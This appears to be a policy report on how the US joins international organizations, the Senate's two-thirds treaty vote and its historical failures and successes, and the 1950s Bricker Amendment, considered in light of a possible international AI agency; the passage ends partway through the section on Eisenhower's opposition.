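# US Senate ratification and American sovereignty demands on international organizations, and what they mean for an AI agency

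## How the United States joins an international organization

An international organization starts as an agreement among governments, usually a charter or a convention, that creates the body, lists its powers and sets how its members vote. A government becomes a member by accepting the agreement. The Constitution describes one way for the United States to do that, in which the president negotiates a treaty and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it before he can ratify it. Presidents and Congress have developed other ways, and most American international agreements now use those. Whichever way a president chooses, members of Congress tend to worry about what the organization can do to a member and whether other countries can make it do so over American objections.

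### From signature to ratification

The Treaty Clause, in Article II, section 2 of the Constitution, gives the president power to make treaties "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", provided that two-thirds of the senators present concur. According to the U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent*, a short history of the clause, small-state delegates to the Constitutional Convention liked an early draft that left treaties to the Senate alone, because every state has an equal say there. The convention eventually divided the power between the Senate and the president. In international law, "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states. In the United States it generally means an agreement that goes through the two-thirds vote, but in Weinberger v. Rossi (1982) the Supreme Court read the word in a statute to also cover binding agreements that never went to the Senate.

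The process begins in the executive branch, where diplomats negotiate and sign the text and the president decides whether to send it to the Senate as a treaty. Senators can pressure the president to submit an agreement. In the interview *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, recalls a chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee who threatened to stall diplomatic appointments until the president submitted a particular agreement. Signature alone does not usually commit the country. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a survey written for Congress by one of its staff attorneys, explains that most modern treaties take effect only after the parties exchange or deposit formal instruments of ratification.

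According to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, a treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The committee can report it to the full Senate, with or without a favorable recommendation, or do nothing. If the committee does nothing, the treaty stays there from one Congress to the next, possibly for decades, until the Senate disposes of it or agrees to return it to the president.

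If the committee reports the treaty, the full Senate may first amend the text, though it often agrees to skip that stage. The decisive vote is on a separate document, the resolution of ratification, which states that the Senate advises and consents. Senators can attach conditions to this resolution. A reservation changes the legal obligations of the United States under the treaty, while an understanding records how the Senate interprets a provision. Adding a condition takes a simple majority, but passing the resolution takes two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, 67 must be in favor, so 34 can defeat a treaty. If ten are absent, 60 votes are enough to pass it.

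The Senate's approval allows the president to ratify the treaty, though people often call the approval itself ratification. The president may still decline, and he cannot ratify while rejecting the Senate's conditions. If he goes ahead, the secretary of state prepares an instrument of ratification containing most or all of the Senate's resolution. For a treaty with one other country, the two governments exchange instruments. For a treaty with many parties, the United States deposits its instrument with whoever keeps the records, usually an international organization such as the United Nations. The agreement binds the country internationally only after this step. Within the United States, courts can apply some treaties directly (lawyers call these self-executing), while others need a further act of Congress.

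### Agreements without the two-thirds vote

An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. It binds the United States under international law as firmly as a treaty does, but the president's authority to make it comes from a different source. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements.

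Congress can authorize the United States to join an international organization by ordinary statute, which needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature. An agreement made this way is called a congressional-executive agreement. The United States joined the World Trade Organization through one in the 1990s, so the method can work for large organizations as well as bilateral deals. Congress can also authorize agreements before they are written. In 1792 it authorized the postmaster general to arrange the exchange of letters with foreign post offices, without a separate vote on each arrangement.

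A president can also make a sole executive agreement, which rests on his own constitutional powers. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War is an example. An executive agreement may instead rest on an earlier treaty. Treaties between the United States and Mexico created the International Boundary and Water Commission, whose decisions, known as minutes, the United States can approve case by case. Only the treaties needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the executive branch handles the minutes.

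Finally, the president can make a promise that has no legal force. The best-known case is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Obama administration treated as a political commitment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023), such promises do not change existing law, though they may create moral and political pressure to comply. Congress can still require a review of them. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act required the president to submit any agreement on Iran's nuclear program to Congress, whether or not it was binding.

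Lawyers dispute how far these routes can replace the treaty, but a statute can be easier to pass. A president with the support of 55 senators and a House majority may well get a statute through, depending on how the Senate handles debate, but would be twelve votes short of the two-thirds needed for a treaty if all senators voted.

### How organizations decide

Once a country joins an organization, its risk of being outvoted depends on the voting rule. The simplest rule gives each state one vote, regardless of its economic weight or AI capabilities. The United Nations General Assembly uses this rule, and the United States regularly loses votes there. On February 12, 2026, the Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel,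 Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

Margins like that also occur on subjects other than AI. In November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, with only Argentina and Israel joining the United States in voting against it. The same committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, the European Union's members, Japan and Canada all voted against it. The 79 supporters were fewer than half of the Assembly's 193 members. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions, while CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports 42.

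Some organizations require a special majority, such as two-thirds or more, before they act. This protects a minority only if it is large enough to block the decision. A two-thirds rule would have protected the 57 in November, since 79 is well short of two-thirds of the votes cast, but not the two in February.

Consensus means that members adopt a decision without a vote because nobody objects strongly enough to force one. This gives a determined member bargaining power. The UN's budget committee agreed the 2026 budget of $3.45 billion by consensus, and the American delegate praised the cuts in it and claimed a $570 million saving for the United States, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* (2025). Consensus also produces deadlock. In March 2026, the same committee ended five weeks of talks without agreeing on urgent measures to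 address the UN's cash shortage, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026).

Consensus protects an objecting state more when the charter requires it, because a single objector can then block a decision. If consensus is only customary and the rules allow a vote, an objector can merely force that vote. This happened with the AI panel, when the United States requested a recorded vote and lost.

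Under weighted voting, members have unequal numbers of votes, usually in line with their financial contribution or economic size. The standard example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022) says a simple majority of the weighted votes can approve a loan, while major decisions need 70% or 85%. It puts the American share of the votes at 17.43%, while GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* gives 16.5%. The higher number is almost the same as the American share of the fund's capital, which may explain the difference. Both figures are above 15%, so the United States can block any decision that needs 85%.

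This is a veto, the power of one member to stop a decision alone, although it results from arithmetic. A charter can also grant a veto expressly. Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine votes in the Security Council for any decision of substance, including the concurring votes of the five permanent members. The United States is a permanent member. In practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. Procedural matters need any nine votes, so a permanent member can be outvoted on them.

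### The same objection under six rules

In a hypothetical agency with ten members, member A holds 20% of the weighted votes, member B holds 16%, and the other eight hold 8% each. A opposes a proposed measure that the other nine support.

| Rule | The measure needs | The measure gets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state one vote, simple majority | 6 of 10 members | 9 | Passes |
| One state one vote, two-thirds | 7 of 10 members | 9 | Passes |
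| Weighted votes, simple majority | More than 50% | 80% | Passes |
| Weighted votes, 85% | 85% | 80% | Fails |
| Consensus that the charter requires | No objection | One objection | Fails |
| Express veto for A | No vote against from A | A votes against | Fails |

A has the same size, opinion and lack of allies in every row, but it loses in the first three and is safe in the last three, even though the third and fourth rows use the same weights. A is safe when the threshold is high enough for its share to block, and having the most votes is not enough.

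A country can also lose a veto that depends on its share of the votes. Suppose A's economy grows more slowly than the others and its share drops to 14%. The other nine now hold 86%, enough to pass the measure under the unchanged 85% rule. The United States could lose its veto at the IMF in a similar way. If the fund redistributed all its votes strictly by its current formula, the American share would fall to 13.99%, too low for a veto, and China's would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%, according to a calculation from Boston University. The same analysis calls that option a non-starter in current negotiations.

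A high threshold helps a country block decisions it opposes, but it also makes it harder for that country to get the agency to act. In the imaginary agency, if A proposes something and only B objects, A gets 84% of the vote and fails, because the rule that lets A block the others also lets B block A. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites similar research on the IMF by Leech, who used an index of each member's voting power and found that American power at the fund far exceeds the country's share of the votes but falls steeply as the required majority rises.

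Many organizations leave daily business to a smaller board, and a member without a seat on it has no vote there. The United States has its own seat on the IMF's 24-member executive board, while most countries share a director with others. A guaranteed seat, which a member holds without needing to be elected, ensures a voice and a vote but not a veto.

### Recommending, inspecting and binding

How much losing a vote matters depends on the body's powers. If an organization can only publish findings or recommend action, its members are free to ignore it. The UN's AI panel, which writes an annual scientific assessment, is of this kind, so the 117–2 vote gave the United States no new legal duty to change its AI policy. The US–Mexico commission's power is nearly as limited, since the United States can accept or refuse its minutes one by one.

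The power to inspect goes further, because a member must let outsiders see its facilities or records, and what they find may embarrass it or expose commercial and military secrets. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, for example, check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IMF has the milder power to monitor its members' economic policies, and it relies on pressure from other governments and financial markets to get its advice followed.

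A body with the power to bind can impose a legal duty that a member did not separately agree to. The Security Council can do this to UN members because they agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. An organization's powers may also vary by subject. The General Assembly mostly makes recommendations, but contributions to the UN budget are mandatory, and a member whose unpaid dues reach two full years' worth loses its vote in the Assembly.

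An AI agency could recommend a limit on the computing power used to train a model, send inspectors into data centers to check whether companies keep to a limit, or set a limit that governments must enforce. The American veto matters most in the last case, because without it a majority of other countries could decide what American companies may build. It also matters for inspections if the majority chooses which sites the inspectors visit.

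### The question about AI

Here, "AI agency" means a proposed international body with powers over advanced AI, such as inspection, licensing or limits on development. The US government is currently hostile to any such body. AP (2026) reported that when the Assembly voted on the scientific panel, which has none of those powers, the American delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. CNews reported that an American representative again opposed global governance of AI at the Security Council in September 2026.

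A new administration might want an international AI agency, or an accident might lead the present one to support it. Other governments might then refuse to give the United States a veto, or might offer one only if China received the same. Could a president get approval for an agency without an American veto, either from 67 senators or by a route that doesn't need that many? Would the approval last once he had left office and a new Congress controlled the money?

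## The two-thirds vote and how treaties fail

Sixty-seven votes are always enough to approve a treaty, but it has to reach the Senate floor first. Opponents have several chances to stop or change it before then, and most of these take fewer than 34 senators.

### Getting a treaty to a vote

When the president submits a treaty, the Senate refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee and normally lifts an old rule that would keep the text secret. The committee's rules, published on GovInfo, give it a "special responsibility" to help the Senate with treaties. In practice the chairman decides whether the committee holds hearings on a treaty and when it votes. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees often hold hearings too, but only Foreign Relations writes the resolution of ratification, according to *The Basics of Treaty Ratification in the U.S. Senate* (2010), an explainer by the Council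 for a Livable World, an arms control campaign group.

A committee chairman who dislikes a treaty can stall it by not holding hearings. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused for two years to schedule hearings on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after Bill Clinton submitted it in 1997.

If the committee votes to report a treaty, it goes on the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations ready for the full Senate. It must wait there for a day unless all senators agree otherwise. The Congressional Research Service explains that if a Congress ends before the Senate has finished with a reported treaty, the treaty goes back to the committee, which must report it again. This has happened twice to the UN convention on discrimination against women. The United States signed it in 1980, and the committee reported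 it in 1994 and 2002, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

The majority leader can bring up a treaty with a motion that opponents cannot debate, but they can debate the treaty itself until 60 senators vote to limit debate, a procedure called cloture. The Senate then has 30 more hours, which must also cover any remaining amendments and reservations. Supporters who have 67 votes can also win cloture, so opponents cannot defeat the treaty by prolonging debate. They can still use up several days of floor time, and a majority leader with spending bills and judicial nominations waiting may decide that the treaty isn't worth it.

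Conditions, unlike approval, need only a simple majority, which gives opponents more influence than their numbers suggest. In a full Senate, 34 opponents can attach a condition with the votes of 17 of the treaty's supporters and still vote against the treaty afterward. If the condition is bad enough, the president or the other countries may reject it. But conditions can also win votes from doubtful senators, and some resolutions become very long as a result. The resolution for the 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear weapons was longer than the treaty, according to the Council for a Livable World.

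Permanently rejecting a treaty is also difficult, because a motion to postpone it indefinitely needs a two-thirds vote, just as approval does. A treaty with 50 supporters and 50 opponents therefore remains pending unless the Senate agrees to send it back to the president.

### Two yes votes for every no

Only senators who vote yes or no count toward the two-thirds, so a treaty passes if it gets at least two yes votes for every no. Thirty-four no votes are therefore always enough to block it, and they could come from as few as 17 states.

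The two-to-one ratio also means that an absent opponent helps a treaty more than an absent supporter hurts it. If 66 senators support a treaty and 34 oppose it, it fails by one vote, but if one opponent is absent, it passes 66 to 33. A treaty with 67 supporters and 33 opponents still passes if one supporter is absent, but if two are absent, it fails 65 to 33.

The numbers change more when many senators are away. On December 3, 2026, 13 senators missed a procedural vote on a group of nominations, according to Yeas & Nays' *Senate roll call 293* (2026). With 87 senators voting, a treaty would have needed 58 votes, and 30 senators could have blocked it. Cloture, which ends debate, would still have needed 60 votes, two more than approval, because its threshold is three-fifths of all senators, including those absent.

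Attendance tends to be much better when a treaty is in doubt. No more than four senators missed the final vote on the test ban in 1999, the New START arms treaty in 2010, the disabilities convention in 2012 or the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants in 2022. A president who wants an AI treaty should probably plan on needing 64 to 66 votes.

### Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles made peace with Germany after the First World War and created the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, helped negotiate it. In 1919 the Republicans held a narrow majority in the Senate, and Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts was their leader and the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He spent about two weeks reading the treaty aloud in committee, then held six weeks of hearings while opponents campaigned against it.

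Lodge's argument with Wilson was largely about who could commit the United States to act. Article X of the League's covenant obliged members to protect one another's territory against aggression. The United States would have had a permanent seat on the League's Council, which usually needed unanimous agreement, so it could have vetoed most Council decisions. Many senators thought this was not enough. Lodge proposed 14 reservations. With one of them, the United States would have accepted no obligation under Article X unless Congress agreed in the particular case. Britain, its dominions and India would together have had six votes in the League's Assembly, and under another reservation the United States would not have accepted any decision in which a member and its dominions or colonies had together cast more than one vote.

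Wilson told Democrats to vote against the treaty with these reservations. On November 19, 1919, most of them did, along with the irreconcilables, a group of mainly Republican senators who opposed joining the League on any terms. The treaty lost 39 to 55, and 41 to 51 when the Senate voted again the same day. The Senate then voted on the treaty without reservations, and it lost 38 to 53.

The Senate voted again on March 19, 1920, with a revised set of reservations. This time 21 Democrats voted yes against Wilson's wishes, and the treaty got 49 votes to 35, seven short of the two-thirds it needed. The no votes came from 23 Democrats, most of whom supported the League, and 12 irreconcilables. If seven of those Democrats had switched, the Senate would have approved the treaty, though Wilson might well have refused to ratify it with the reservations.

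The isolationist senators, known as the irreconcilables, were far too few to defeat the treaty alone, though its defeat is often described as their victory. It failed because senators who thought the conditions had ruined it voted with them. The irreconcilables had also helped to pass those conditions, which needed only a simple majority. An AI agency could run into the same problem if its strongest supporters and strongest opponents both dislike the version that reaches a final vote.

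### The World Court

Senators were also wary of the Permanent Court of International Justice, or World Court, which sat in The Hague and settled disputes between states. In 1926 the Senate voted 76 to 17 to join, on the condition that the court could not give an advisory opinion without US consent on any question in which the United States claimed an interest. The other members would not accept this condition as written, and the United States did not join.

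Franklin Roosevelt tried again in January 1935. The Democrats held 69 of the 96 seats, enough to reach two-thirds without any Republican votes. Charles Coughlin, a priest with a huge radio audience, urged listeners to contact their senators, and telegrams against the court poured in. The vote on January 29 was 52 to 36, again seven short of two-thirds. Only 27 senators were not Democrats, so at least nine Democrats voted no.

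This defeat suggests that even a big election win may not be enough to get an AI agency through the Senate. A majority of senators supported joining the court, as did a popular president whose party had an enormous majority. Joining would not have obliged the United States to let the court judge its disputes, but enough senators opposed it because they disliked where membership might lead.

### The test ban and the disabilities convention

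The test ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. After Helms blocked it for two years, Democrats demanded action. In the fall of 1999, Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, offered them a vote within about two weeks. They accepted and then discovered how few votes they had. Clinton asked Lott to postpone, but some Republicans would not agree to change the schedule.

On October 13, 1999, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty got 48 votes to 51, with one senator voting "present". Only four Republicans supported it. Unlike Versailles in 1920 and the World Court, it did not get a simple majority, so it would also have failed as an ordinary statute. Senators mostly argued about whether other countries could cheat and whether American warheads would stay reliable without testing. The treaty would also have let a 51-member council send inspectors to a country if 30 members voted for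 it, and the United States could not have vetoed the inspection. It's hard to tell how many senators voted no because of that rule, but an AI agency with inspectors might need a similar one.

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities should have been easier to ratify. The George W. Bush administration had taken part in the negotiations, and much of the text resembled American disability law. A committee of experts reviews members' reports and makes recommendations, but it cannot give governments orders. The resolution of ratification included an explicit statement that the committee's conclusions would not bind the United States.

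Opponents argued that the convention could still interfere with American sovereignty and with parents' decisions about their children, including home schooling. In September 2012, 36 Republican senators, two more than needed to block a treaty, had also signed a letter opposing votes on any treaty in the session after the November election. On December 4 the convention failed by 61 votes to 38, five short of the 66 it needed. Eight Republicans voted yes. The committee approved it again in 2014, but the full Senate did not vote on it.

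Some of the 38 may have objected mainly to the timing. Even so, the sovereignty argument was effective against a body that could only make recommendations, and it would presumably be stronger against one that could license AI models.

The 61 votes would have been enough to pass a statute, since cloture takes 60. In the 1930s the Senate voted down a treaty with Canada on a waterway along the St. Lawrence River, but Congress later approved the seaway by statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001). Senators who expect to be in the minority have a reason to block this route. A bill introduced in January 2026 would require the Senate's advice and consent for any international climate agreement. AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026) lists 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democrats. Opponents of an AI agency might want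 a similar law.

### Treaties that passed

New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia, limited each side's deployed nuclear warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. In March 2010 the Council for a Livable World thought the Senate could approve it within five or six months if opponents didn't hold it up, but approval took more than eight. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who led the negotiations for his party, wanted more money for the American nuclear arsenal, and the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years. Kyl still voted no, but 13 other Republicans voted yes, and the treaty passed 71 to 26 on December 22.

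The Kigali Amendment commits countries to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. Republicans usually oppose climate agreements, but American manufacturers had already developed substitutes and wanted the amendment. Congress had also ordered similar cuts by statute in 2020, so joining changed little at home. The Senate added a declaration that China is not a developing country, with no senator opposed. It approved the amendment by 69 to 27 on September 21, 2022, with 21 Republicans in favor.

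A month earlier, on August 3, the Senate had approved the admission of Finland and Sweden to NATO 95 to 1. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, had proposed a reservation stating that the alliance's promise of mutual defense did not replace Congress's power to declare war. The reservation was much like what Lodge had wanted in 1919, and the Senate rejected it 87 to 10. NATO decides by consensus, so the other members cannot outvote the United States.

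| Final vote | Yes | No | Needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles with reservations, November 1919 (first vote) | 39 | 55 | 63 | 24 short |
| Versailles without reservations, November 1919 | 38 | 53 | 61 | 23 short |
| Versailles with reservations, March 1920 | 49 | 35 | 56 | 7 short |
| World Court, 1935 | 52 | 36 | 59 | 7 short |
| Nuclear test ban, 1999 | 48 | 51 | 66 | 18 short |
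| New START, 2010 | 71 | 26 | 65 | 6 to spare |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | 61 | 38 | 66 | 5 short |
| Finland and Sweden in NATO, 2022 | 95 | 1 | 64 | 31 to spare |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 69 | 27 | 64 | 5 to spare |

No Democrat voted against the test ban, New START, the disabilities convention or Kigali, all of which a Democratic president supported. The outcome depended on Republicans, of whom 4 of 55 voted for the test ban, 13 of 42 for New START, 8 of 47 for the disabilities convention and 21 of 50 for Kigali. Party clearly mattered, but the two treaties that passed also offered Republicans something. New START brought money for nuclear weapons, and Kigali brought a market for American companies. Four treaties are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that an AI treaty would be in trouble if the only arguments it offered Republicans were about international cooperation.

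### Treaties that never got a vote

The table leaves out most of the failures. The Congressional Research Service counts only three treaties that the Senate definitively rejected between Versailles and 2000, including the one on joining the World Court. The Senate rejected several others, including the test ban and, in 1960, a protocol on compulsory settlement of disputes, but kept them technically pending through a motion to reconsider. More often, it has not voted on treaties that lacked support, and they have stayed in committee until a president withdrew them or negotiators replaced them.

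A convention on workers' freedom to form unions has been with the Senate since 1949. The United Nations agreement on protecting marine life in the high seas arrived in December 2024, and as of August 2026 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's online list, *Treaties*, showed no action on it since then. The same list gives January 2017 as the last action on a tax treaty with Poland. Few senators probably feel strongly about that treaty, so a treaty can stall without powerful opponents.

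Presidents also hold back treaties they expect to lose. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits only for rich countries, but Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. An AI treaty with weak support would probably also never get a vote. Its supporters would then have no roll call showing how many senators they still had to persuade, and its opponents would not have to defend a vote against it.

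### The Senate from January 2027

The Congress elected in 2024 has done very little with treaties. As of August 2026, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee listed only one treaty that had arrived during that Congress, on legal assistance with the United Arab Emirates. The last action listed for it was on January 14, 2025, before Donald Trump took office. The list is not fully reliable, since it gives 2017 as the last action on a tax agreement with Japan that the Senate approved in 2019, but it shows no treaty submitted by Trump in the first 18 months of his second term.

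Republicans hold 53 seats in the current Senate and Democrats 47, according to CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026). Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 elections and will hold 56 to the Republicans' 44 in January. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the 56 include two senators who caucus with the party. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, is set to chair the Foreign Relations Committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026), so a Democrat will decide whether any treaty Trump submits gets a hearing.

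If everyone votes, Trump will need at least 23 Democratic votes for a treaty, even if all 44 Republicans support it. In the previous Senate he needed 14. A Democratic president with the same 56 seats would need 11 Republicans. Political scientists call the senator whose vote decides the outcome the pivotal senator, who is the 67th when all 100 are ranked from most to least favorable. For a treaty that every Democrat likes more than any Republican does, that is the eleventh most sympathetic Republican. Kigali and New START both won more than 11 Republican votes. The disabilities convention won eight, so it would still have fallen three votes short in this Senate.

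Democrats may also change the legislative filibuster, the use of long debate to block a bill. Shutt and Figueroa report in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* that the party will soon discuss changes. With 56 seats, Democrats cannot reach the 60 votes needed to end debate on their own. Ending the filibuster would let a simple majority pass a statute authorizing an AI agency, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. It would not change the two-thirds vote needed for a treaty, because the Constitution sets that threshold.

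Trump's term runs until January 2029, and voters will fill about a third of the Senate's seats in November 2028. The next president will therefore face a different Senate, but will almost certainly also need votes from the other party to get a treaty approved. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s.

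## The Bricker Amendment fight of the 1950s

After the Second World War, many senators decided that the two-thirds vote required for treaties did not protect them enough. They worried that a treaty could change domestic law in ways that Congress could not, and that a president could avoid the Senate altogether with an executive agreement. John Bricker, an Ohio Republican who had run for vice president in 1944, wanted to amend the Constitution to prevent both. He and his allies wrote several versions between 1951 and 1957, and historians call all of them the Bricker Amendment. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. In February 1954, one version fell one vote short of two-thirds in the Senate.

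### The court cases behind the fear

Under Article VI of the Constitution, federal laws made "in pursuance" of the Constitution are the supreme law of the land, and so are treaties made "under the authority of the United States". State judges must follow both, whatever their own state's laws say. Bricker's supporters argued that, under this wording, a federal law had to obey the Constitution but a treaty might only have to go through the proper steps. Their opponents replied that the framers chose the words to keep older treaties in force, especially the 1783 peace treaty with Britain. According to *The Movement for the Bricker Amendment* (Dielman, 1980), Bricker's side accepted this history but did not trust the Supreme Court to stick to it.

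The case they cited most was Missouri v. Holland (1920). Congress had passed a law in 1913 to protect migratory birds, and lower courts ruled that the Constitution gave it no power to do so. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden named Holland from enforcing the new law, but the Supreme Court upheld it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a treaty followed by a statute could deal with matters that a statute alone could not. He acknowledged that the treaty power had limits but did not say what they were.

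Critics concluded that a president and two-thirds of the Senate could, by treaty, give Congress a power that should have required a constitutional amendment. In 1953 the columnist Raymond Moley complained that an international duck now had better protection than an American citizen.

Two other cases concerned an agreement on which the Senate never voted. Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet government in 1933 and, in an exchange of letters with its foreign minister, took over Soviet claims to Russian property in the United States. In United States v. Belmont (1937), which concerned a Russian company's deposit with a New York banker, the Supreme Court held that the agreement did not need the Senate's consent and that New York's policy could not override it. In United States v. Pink (1942), the Court ordered New York's superintendent of insurance to hand over the assets of a Russian insurance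 company, and ruled that the Fifth Amendment's protection of property did not prevent this.

Senators already had reasons to dislike executive agreements. Between 1940 and 1949, presidents signed eight times as many executive agreements as treaties, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, a short history of the fight. One was the Yalta agreement of 1945, which Republicans blamed for Soviet control of Eastern Europe. When Senator Guy Gillette, an Iowa Democrat, asked the State Department how a treaty differed from an executive agreement, the department apparently answered only that a treaty had to go to the Senate and an executive agreement did not.

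The courts did set some limits. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports because it contradicted an act of Congress. The Supreme Court had said in 1870 that a treaty could not change the Constitution, but the case concerned a different question, so lawyers could dispute how much weight the remark carried. In 1952 John Foster Dulles, a prominent lawyer who later became Dwight Eisenhower's secretary of state, told a bar association meeting that treaties could override the Constitution and cut across the Bill of Rights, and Bricker's supporters quoted him for years.

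The danger already seemed real in California, where a state appeals court used a treaty in 1950 to overturn a state law that Congress had never touched. The law barred Japanese immigrants, among others, from owning land, and Sei Fujii, a Japanese immigrant, had challenged it. The court ruled that the law conflicted with the United Nations Charter, which commits members to promote human rights without distinction of race. Two years later the California Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because the Charter did not replace domestic legislation by itself. Fujii still won, because the court found that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

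### Frank Holman, the UN and segregation

Frank Holman, a Seattle lawyer who became president of the American Bar Association (ABA) in the late 1940s, toured the country to warn against "treaty law". He was alarmed by the human rights texts that the UN was drafting, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which covered health care, employment and even vacations. Holman wrote to Secretary of State George Marshall about it and was told it was only a declaration, without legal force.

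In 1949 President Harry Truman sent the Senate the Genocide Convention, which would be binding if ratified. Its definition of genocide included causing "serious mental harm" to members of a racial or religious group. Holman claimed that a white driver who accidentally killed a Black child could end up in The Hague on a genocide charge. Herbert Brownell, Eisenhower's attorney general, called the scenario outlandish. Duane Tananbaum, the leading historian of the fight, found that most of the ABA's objections to the convention had no basis in reality.

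Bricker had a better argument about a draft statute for an international criminal court. On his reading, as Dielman summarizes it, Americans could have been tried abroad without a jury, sometimes in secret, and convicted by a majority of the judges with no right of appeal. The statute was only a draft and would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but its procedures did fall short of the Bill of Rights.

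Southern Democrats had another reason to support the amendment. They maintained that the Constitution gave Congress no power to outlaw segregation, but Missouri v. Holland suggested that Congress could pass a civil rights law to carry out a human rights treaty if the Senate approved one. The Council on Foreign Relations puts fear of such a law at the core of the campaign against the treaties. The fear had some basis, because lawyers in New York and Michigan had already used the UN Charter to challenge agreements that kept Black families from buying homes, though the courts there rejected the argument.

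Segregation does not explain all the support for the amendment. Doctors feared that a treaty would bring in government health care, and some conservatives wanted to punish the presidency for Yalta and for the Korean War, which Truman had fought without a declaration of war. Bricker seems to have worried most about the UN and executive agreements. But the amendment would never have approached two-thirds of the Senate without southern Democrats.

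### What each version would have changed

| Version | Treaties and the Constitution | Treaties as domestic law | Executive agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricker, February 1952 | No treaty may concern citizens' constitutional rights | Changes federal or state law only as far as Congress provides | May not replace treaties, and expire a year after the president's term unless Congress extends them |
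| Bricker, January 1953 | No effect if it abridges a listed right | Only through an act of Congress | Only as a statute allows |
| Judiciary Committee, June 1953 | No effect if it conflicts | Only through legislation that would be valid without the treaty | Congress may regulate them, and the limits on treaties apply |
| Knowland, July 1953 | No effect if it conflicts | Needs an act of Congress if the Senate says so when it consents | No effect if they conflict with the Constitution |
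| George, January 1954 | No effect if it conflicts | No change | Need an act of Congress to become domestic law |
| Ferguson and Knowland, February 1954 | No effect if it conflicts | No change | No effect if they conflict with the Constitution |

The provision in the first column was the least controversial. Nearly everyone agreed that a treaty should not override the Constitution, but the 1952 wording was careless. Read literally, it would have banned treaties that protected Americans' rights as well as those that threatened them.

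Bricker's first two texts also had clauses on international organizations. The 1952 version barred any treaty or executive agreement from giving such a body powers that the Constitution gives to Congress, the president or the courts. The 1953 version barred any treaty from letting an international organization "supervise, control, or adjudicate" citizens' constitutional rights within the United States, or any other matter essentially within American domestic jurisdiction. An AI agency that licensed models or set binding limits on training would probably have violated the first clause. Under the second, lawyers would have argued over whether a data center in Virginia is a domestic matter when the models trained there can cause harm abroad. Neither clause appears in the later versions, so the leading texts the Senate debated did not directly address the powers of international organizations.

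Senators argued most about the committee's "which clause", a requirement that legislation carrying out a treaty be valid even without the treaty. Arthur Watkins, a Utah Republican, proposed it, largely in the ABA's wording, to undo Missouri v. Holland. Under the clause, Congress could have carried out a treaty only where it already had the power to legislate. On other subjects, each of the 48 states would have had to pass its own law. Eisenhower argued that this would bring the states back into foreign policy, as under the weak national government that preceded the Constitution. The clause would matter less to an AI treaty, since Congress's power over interstate commerce probably already covers companies that sell AI models nationwide.

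The limits on executive agreements would matter more. Under Bricker's 1952 text, an AI agreement that Trump made in his current term would expire in January 2030 unless Congress extended it. Under the George version, such an agreement would still be an international commitment, but companies would not have to obey it until Congress passed a statute. The George version would also end the power that the Court recognized in Belmont and Pink.

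### Eisenhower's opposition

Bricker introduced his 1953 version on January 7, thirteen days before Eisenhower took office. Its 64 sponsors, including Bricker himself, made up two-thirds of the 96 senators and included 45 of the Senate's 48 Republicans. But Dielman found that many senators signed only to make sure the Senate took up the subject, and were not promising to vote for any particular text.

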